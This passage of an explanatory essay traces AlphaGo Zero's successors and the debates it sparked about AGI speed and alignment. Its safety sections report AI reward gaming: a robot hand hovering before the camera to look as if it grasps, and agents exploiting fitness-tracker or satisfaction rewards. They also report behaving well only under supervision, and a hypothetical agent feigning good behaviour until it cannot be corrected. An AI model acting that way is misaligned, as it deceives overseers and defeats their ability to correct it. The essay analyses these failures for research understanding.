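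DeepMind answered most of these objections in the final paper, which *Science* published in December 2018. In a new match of 1,000 games, Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory and three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its lead was about 50 Elo points, half its lead in the first match, so the original conditions may well have favored AlphaZero, but they did not explain its victory. Volunteers later used the published method to build Leela Chess Zero, which beat Stockfish in the final of the 2019 Top Chess Engine Championship, under conditions DeepMind had not chosen.

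### MuZero and learned rules

AlphaZero still needed the rules of the game to search. For many real problems, nobody can write down the rules, and predicting every detail of what will happen is hopeless. But *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) points out that a robot looking for the exit of a building doesn't need to imagine the colour of the bathroom tiles. It can plan with an abstract model that leaves out those details.

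MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in November 2019, learns a model of this kind. Schrittwieser was the first author of its paper. The program consists of three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the observations so far, such as board positions or screen images, into a hidden state s⁰, which is an array of numbers. The function g takes a hidden state and a possible move a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state. The function f takes any hidden state and produces a policy p and a value v, as AlphaGo Zero's network does for a position. The tree search looks ten moves ahead by applying g ten times, without using the rules.

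To train, MuZero takes five consecutive moves from a game it has played and feeds them into g one at a time. It then adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the policies match the search's probabilities, and the values match the later results. The hidden state only has to preserve the information needed for these predictions, so it doesn't have to resemble the board.

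MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games. The result counts against Marcus's prediction, because one algorithm handled both board games and Atari games with less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero. But it also supports his emphasis on structure, because DeepMind still supplied the tree search and the convolutional layers.

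The learned model replaced the rules only inside the search. MuZero still needed to play a real game to find out the effects of its moves, the result, and which moves were legal in the current position. The learned model also didn't reduce the amount of practice needed. The main Atari runs used 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of continuous play. MuZero still scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of actions before scoring any points.

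DeepMind later applied MuZero to compressing YouTube videos, where it chose how much data to use for each frame. The team turned this into a game in which the program competed with its own earlier results, and reported that it used about 4% less data on average. Video compression meets the method's conditions unusually well, because a computer can compress the same clip as often as needed and measure the result.

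### StarCraft and protein folding

AlphaStar applied self-play to StarCraft II, a video game in which players command armies in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. In February 2018 Quanta Magazine still described it as a game in which AI could not beat top humans. By late 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server.

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games, and this alone put it above 84% of players. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning to improve it, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. AlphaStar was much weaker without human data in DeepMind's tests, because random play almost never leads to a sensible strategy in such a long game.

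AlphaStar also used a different form of self-play, training in a league of its current and past versions. The league included "exploiters" that looked for weaknesses in the main programs. This protected AlphaStar against some of the cycles and forgetting that simple self-play can cause. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar chose its actions without a tree search.

DeepMind's most successful prediction was about protein folding, but it succeeded with a different method from the one it had used for Go. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose three-dimensional shape largely determines what it does. Fortune (2020) reports that, around the time of the Lee Sedol match, a documentary crew recorded Hassabis telling Silver, "I'm telling you, we can solve protein folding." In 2018, Quanta Magazine speculated that a program might learn to fold proteins by trying to beat its own best score, since the online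 game Foldit already scored the structures that human players folded.

AlphaFold 2, which largely solved the prediction of single protein structures in 2020, learned from examples rather than self-play. Its training data included about 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over decades, and it compared each protein with related sequences from other organisms. The network also trained on some of its own most confident predictions, but this isn't self-play, because no game or independent check corrected them. Hassabis was right that AI could predict protein structures, but AlphaFold's success is not evidence that AlphaGo Zero's method generalises, because AlphaFold depended on existing examples, which AlphaGo Zero did not use.

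DeepMind's work on new materials resembled the Go loop a little more. GNoME, published in 2023, started with data from existing materials databases. It proposed crystal structures, checked their stability with quantum-mechanical calculations, and trained on the results. It could test its proposals easily, but it had no opponent and no tree search.

### Mathematics and the proof checker

Mathematics meets the conditions better than most subjects outside games. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks every step. The position is a list of statements that still need proof, a move is a step that simplifies or proves one of them, and the program wins when none are left.

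DeepMind's AlphaProof uses AlphaZero's approach to search for mathematical proofs. A network suggests steps and estimates how promising a partial proof is, a tree search explores those steps, and the network learns from the proofs it finds. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. A companion program for geometry solved a fourth, giving the pair a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into the formal language Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants have.

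AlphaProof also started from human knowledge, as its network first learned from text, code and existing human proofs. DeepMind then used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements for practice. Many translations were faulty, but they could still be useful practice because AlphaProof could try to disprove them. For the hardest problems, it generated variations and trained on those before returning to the original.

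In 2025 general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. In August 2026 an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results, with proofs that others could check independently (Taylor, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists later results, including formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow and a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

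These language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so they support only part of the 2017 claim. Learning from checked outcomes has also worked in mathematics, but starting without human knowledge has not.

The learning signal is also often poorer than in Go. AlphaGo Zero's search gave the network a better set of probabilities to learn from at every move. Simple forms of reinforcement learning for language models reward a whole text when its final answer is correct. The training then has to determine which of more than 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, led to that answer, as the introduction to *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview about rebuilding AlphaGo, explains.

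### Tasks without a checker

A proof checker can't show whether a theorem was worth proving. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. As early evidence, they cite their own test of AI agents on open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

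METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found a similar gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The report attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

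This is close to what Etzioni predicted in 2017, though he was too pessimistic about language, where reinforcement learning has become a standard part of training. Developers can also have another model grade open-ended work. But training then rewards whatever that model grades highly, which may not be good work, much as Tay's goal rewarded engagement of any kind.

Models also make mistakes on some tasks whose answers can be checked. Kelly and colleagues tested models on simple questions with definite answers, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer sets of four related questions consistently. Across all the models tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception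 than with text.

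## What did it imply for AGI timelines and safety?

The AMA answers that Go players copied to their own forum were about komi and handicaps, so they don't show what Silver and Schrittwieser thought about AGI in 2017. Within days, other people began arguing about AGI on Facebook and in blog posts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI could quickly surpass human ability, and the economist Robin Hanson replied that one game was weak evidence for this. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was more interested in AlphaGo Zero's training loop, which he thought might help keep powerful systems safe.

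### Yudkowsky and Hanson on speed

Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated for years whether a single AI system might improve so suddenly that it outperformed the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this could happen once an AI began improving itself. Hanson expected slower progress spread over many companies, because he thought most ability comes from accumulated knowledge and specialised components, and no single laboratory could produce all of those.

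In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky argued that the Go result supported his side of the debate. Players had developed openings and tactics over centuries, and DeepMind discarded this knowledge and got a better player. A single laboratory did this with few specialised parts. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human reach, without any AI redesigning itself. He wrote that he would have lost money betting against such speed.

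He expected the reply that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He argued that to rely on this, Hanson would have to assume that the real world is full of facts that people pick up from one another but even a very fast AI would learn slowly.

Yudkowsky's argument is weakest here, because the assumption is quite plausible. He compared three days of training with centuries of human play, but the program played 4.9 million games in those three days. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so the program had about 27 lifetimes of practice. It learned quickly because DeepMind could run many games at once at high speed, and nobody can speed up a clinical trial in the same way. DeepMind's lead was also short-lived, since volunteers and other companies soon built strong programs from the published method.

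Hanson agreed that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could overtake everyone else at as wide a range of tasks as the economy includes. Computer science has many simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that beat people at particular jobs, and he counted AlphaGo Zero as one more. Most useful software combines such tools in complicated ways, so he expected human-level AI to be complicated too. He thought progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

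A commenter complained that Hanson was treating AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence, and Hanson answered that it was the difference between having N simple tools and having N + 1. But this count treats all tools alike, when a tool that replaces a dozen others makes the whole system simpler. AlphaGo Zero had done this on a small scale by doing without human games, handcrafted inputs and rollouts. Another commenter found Hanson's view more convincing, but would have moved towards Yudkowsky's if AI systems kept gaining ability over the long run without becoming more complex.

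Language models have since provided some evidence of that kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting years later on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky (2017), thought that much of the argument also fitted OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. These models used a simple, standard architecture and a great deal of computing power, and they had beaten many specialised programs even without extra training for each task. That supports Yudkowsky's view of architecture. But the models learned from human writing, which is the sort of accumulated knowledge that Hanson considered important, so they also support his view.

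No single laboratory has left the others behind. By September 2026, Fortune (2026) was describing a perception that DeepMind was struggling, as well-known researchers left to join rivals.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says he could change his mind if he saw single large innovations that greatly improve a system's performance, or evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates. He also suggests tracking how many American jobs machines take over, as a rough measure of AI's progress.

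### Christiano and the training loop

Christiano was concerned with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. A reinforcement learner maximises whatever reward its designers write down, and nobody knows how to write one that captures everything people care about. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) suggested that AlphaGo Zero's training loop offered a way round this problem.

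The search improves on the network's quick guesses, a step Christiano calls amplification. The training that follows is known as distillation. He proposed keeping the loop but replacing the tree search with something safer. For example, a question-answering system asked whether a town should build a flood barrier could split the question into parts, such as the barrier's cost and the likely damage without it. Copies of the system would answer each part, and the system would combine the answers. Training would then teach it to give the combined answer directly, so it could start on harder questions.

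The plan needs a starting system that is already close to aligned, and both steps must preserve that alignment however many times the loop repeats. Christiano accepted that tree search aimed at a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but he hoped that letting a well-meaning system think for longer would preserve it.

Distillation is probably the weakest part. Ofer, a commenter on the post, objected that ordinary supervised learning is not safe in itself, and considered this the hardest part of the approach. KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups illustrates the difficulty. Yudkowsky also had doubts about amplification, arguing that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned, because each part may have access to too little of the work to determine what the whole is doing.

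Another commenter pointed out that Go has a safeguard that question-answering lacks. However badly both sides play, someone eventually wins, and the result keeps the network's estimates tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded in this respect and more likely to be stable. (The LessWrong user fig, in *fig's Shortform*, later noted that his post gets some details of the program wrong, including the use of rollouts, but the analogy doesn't depend on them.)

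A safe version might also be too slow to compete. Christiano wrote in another 2017 post that the chance of the basic strategy eventually working for state-of-the-art reinforcement learning was "perhaps as high as 50%". Ofer, using a narrower definition of the method, gave only a 10% chance that a laboratory could build an aligned AGI this way in at most five times as long as an unrestricted one, and a 60% chance that it could do so in at most a hundred times as long. These are personal guesses, but they explain why Ofer thought the method would need help from governments.

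### DeepMind's work on safety

Christiano had already worked with DeepMind on the problem of writing down a reward. In June 2017, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for learning one from human preferences. A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the program then uses reinforcement learning to earn as much predicted reward as it can. If R is the total reward that the model predicts for a clip, the probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B is

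P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Except for its scale, this is the Elo formula with rewards in place of ratings. A clip whose predicted reward is one point higher should win 73% of comparisons. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code, from about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour.

The method rewards whatever looks good to the person watching. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

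In November 2017, the month after the AMA, DeepMind released the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of eight tiny worlds for testing whether reinforcement learners behave safely. In many of them, the program learns to maximise the reward it receives, while a hidden score measures what the designers want. In one world, taking a shortcut reduces the reward only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score penalises the shortcut every time, so a program that behaves well only under supervision earns a high reward and a poor hidden score. DeepMind tried two standard learning algorithms on the set, and neither could solve it satisfactorily.

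In Go, the designers want the program to win, and they reward it for winning. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore very weak evidence of how a similar program would behave when its reward only approximates what people want.

In April 2025, DeepMind published a long paper on technical AGI safety that planned for much nearer-term systems. DeepMind considered it plausible that by 2030 AI would match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper concentrates on people deliberately misusing AI and on AI knowingly acting against its developers' wishes. To guard against the second danger, DeepMind proposed training models well, partly by having AI systems help people judge work that is too hard to check unaided, an idea close to Christiano's amplification. Developers would also monitor and restrict the models in case the training had failed. The Gridworlds tested only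 whether a program had learned to behave well, whereas this plan also covers what to do if it hasn't.

### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

In the same month, Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI had gained breadth from human data but lost AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge for itself. They expected future agents to learn over months or years, mostly from the results of their own actions.

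This made them critical of the kind of training that Christiano and DeepMind had helped to start. They argued that when a person judges an action before seeing its consequences, the agent can't discover strategies that the person fails to appreciate. They wanted "grounded" rewards, which are based on what happens after the action. For example, a grounded reward for a cake recipe would come from someone who has eaten the cake rather than from an expert who has only read the recipe.

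Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup*, illustrates the point with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Expert commentators were sure the move was a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to AlphaGo's victory. Human raters might have trained the program not to play it.

Silver and Sutton proposed a reward that adapts, because a single measured signal is a poor guide to what people want. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a neural network would combine signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a reward, and the agent would learn to maximise it. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust how it combined the signals to improve those reports. A little human feedback could therefore guide a lot of independent learning.

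Silver and Sutton acknowledged that such agents would increase some risks. People would have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts alone over long periods, and an agent that doesn't reason in human terms may be harder to understand. They also saw advantages. An agent could notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour, and people could gradually correct a bad reward. For example, if an AI were told to make paperclips, its reward would change when people showed concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They added that there was "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

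This applies Silver's remedy for delusions, more trial and error, to mistaken rewards. But the remedy worked in Go because AlphaGo Zero could not change the rules that decided who won. An agent in the real world can affect the people and instruments that supply its feedback.

A researcher who works full-time on aligning this type of AI made that objection at length in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The researcher agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will be reinforcement learners, but thinks their safety plan would fail. If the reward depends on steps recorded by a fitness tracker, an agent can earn more by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on the user's satisfaction, the agent can pressure the user into giving good reports. Letting feedback choose among many possible rewards doesn't help if they all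 lead to dangerous behaviour when an agent pursues them hard enough.

Developers now deal with such failures by switching the program off, changing the reward and trying again. The critic expects this to work for a long time, until an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. The agent would then have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. Good results before that point would provide little reassurance, because a deceptive agent would produce them too.

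The argument shows convincingly that adjusting the reward is not a solution by itself. It is less convincing on how likely disaster is, because it assumes an agent that pursues its goal single-mindedly and can plan around its makers. No experiment has yet tested the proposal with such an agent. The critic concedes that today's language models are different, because they take much of their behaviour from human writing, and believes that a safe reward probably exists. A commenter suggested that developers might have to solve reward gaming anyway to build very capable systems. The critic replied that ordinary debugging would fix present-day cases without new ideas, so fixing them would not show that anyone had solved the harder problem.

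A later reply, *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), supports the general direction but warns that an agent's continual adaptation can also strengthen a flawed objective. Some of Silver's colleagues at DeepMind were also cautious. They had been studying MONA, a training technique meant to keep agents from carrying out long-term plans that people don't understand. Silver and Sutton saw the ability to find such plans as a main attraction of learning from experience.

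Silver and Sutton also offered the reassurance that the need for physical experiments may limit how fast AI can improve itself. This argument holds for drug development, which requires trials in patients. It is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check results in seconds, and much AI research is programming.

### What the two guests expected next

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, a London company formed two months earlier. Kahn reports that Silver told people it would build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Superintelligence here means AI that is smarter than any human, and perhaps than all of humanity. Investors took the idea seriously, though that doesn't show it works. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, which Fortune calls Europe's largest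 seed investment.

His reasoning has changed little since AlphaGo Zero. In a Heidelberg talk reported by Physics World, he said that giving an AI the knowledge people already have "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems by itself. In 2025, he and Sutton called the change to learning from experience "imminent", but they gave no date for AGI.

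Schrittwieser, who had moved to the AI company Anthropic, made more specific predictions in an essay of September 2025. He complained that people kept underestimating AI because they looked at its present mistakes and ignored the trend. He relied partly on METR's finding that the length of software tasks models could complete was doubling about every seven months. He extrapolated from such trends to predict that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries by the end of that year.

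Schrittwieser's forecast continued a trend in language models, while Silver, his AlphaGo colleague, thought those models would reach a limit set by human knowledge. The recent mathematical results fit neither view neatly, because they came from language models that were also trained with reinforcement learning. For Schrittwieser's forecast about whole industries to come true, models would also have to improve at work that can't be checked automatically, and METR's later tests found them much weaker at such work.

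Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has kept to short timelines, though with a wide range. Its *The Problem* (2024) does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and calls a delay of two decades moderately surprising. MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if such AI arrives this decade. Hanson's 2017 estimate of centuries is at least ten times as long. It assumes that progress continues at past rates, an assumption that has become harder to defend as language models have spread across many kinds of work.

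DeepMind is now considering what might follow AGI. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself. Silver's company is pursuing a new paradigm. Yudkowsky had the self-improvement route in mind when he argued with Hanson about foom. AlphaGo Zero did not test that route, because people designed its network, search and training algorithm.
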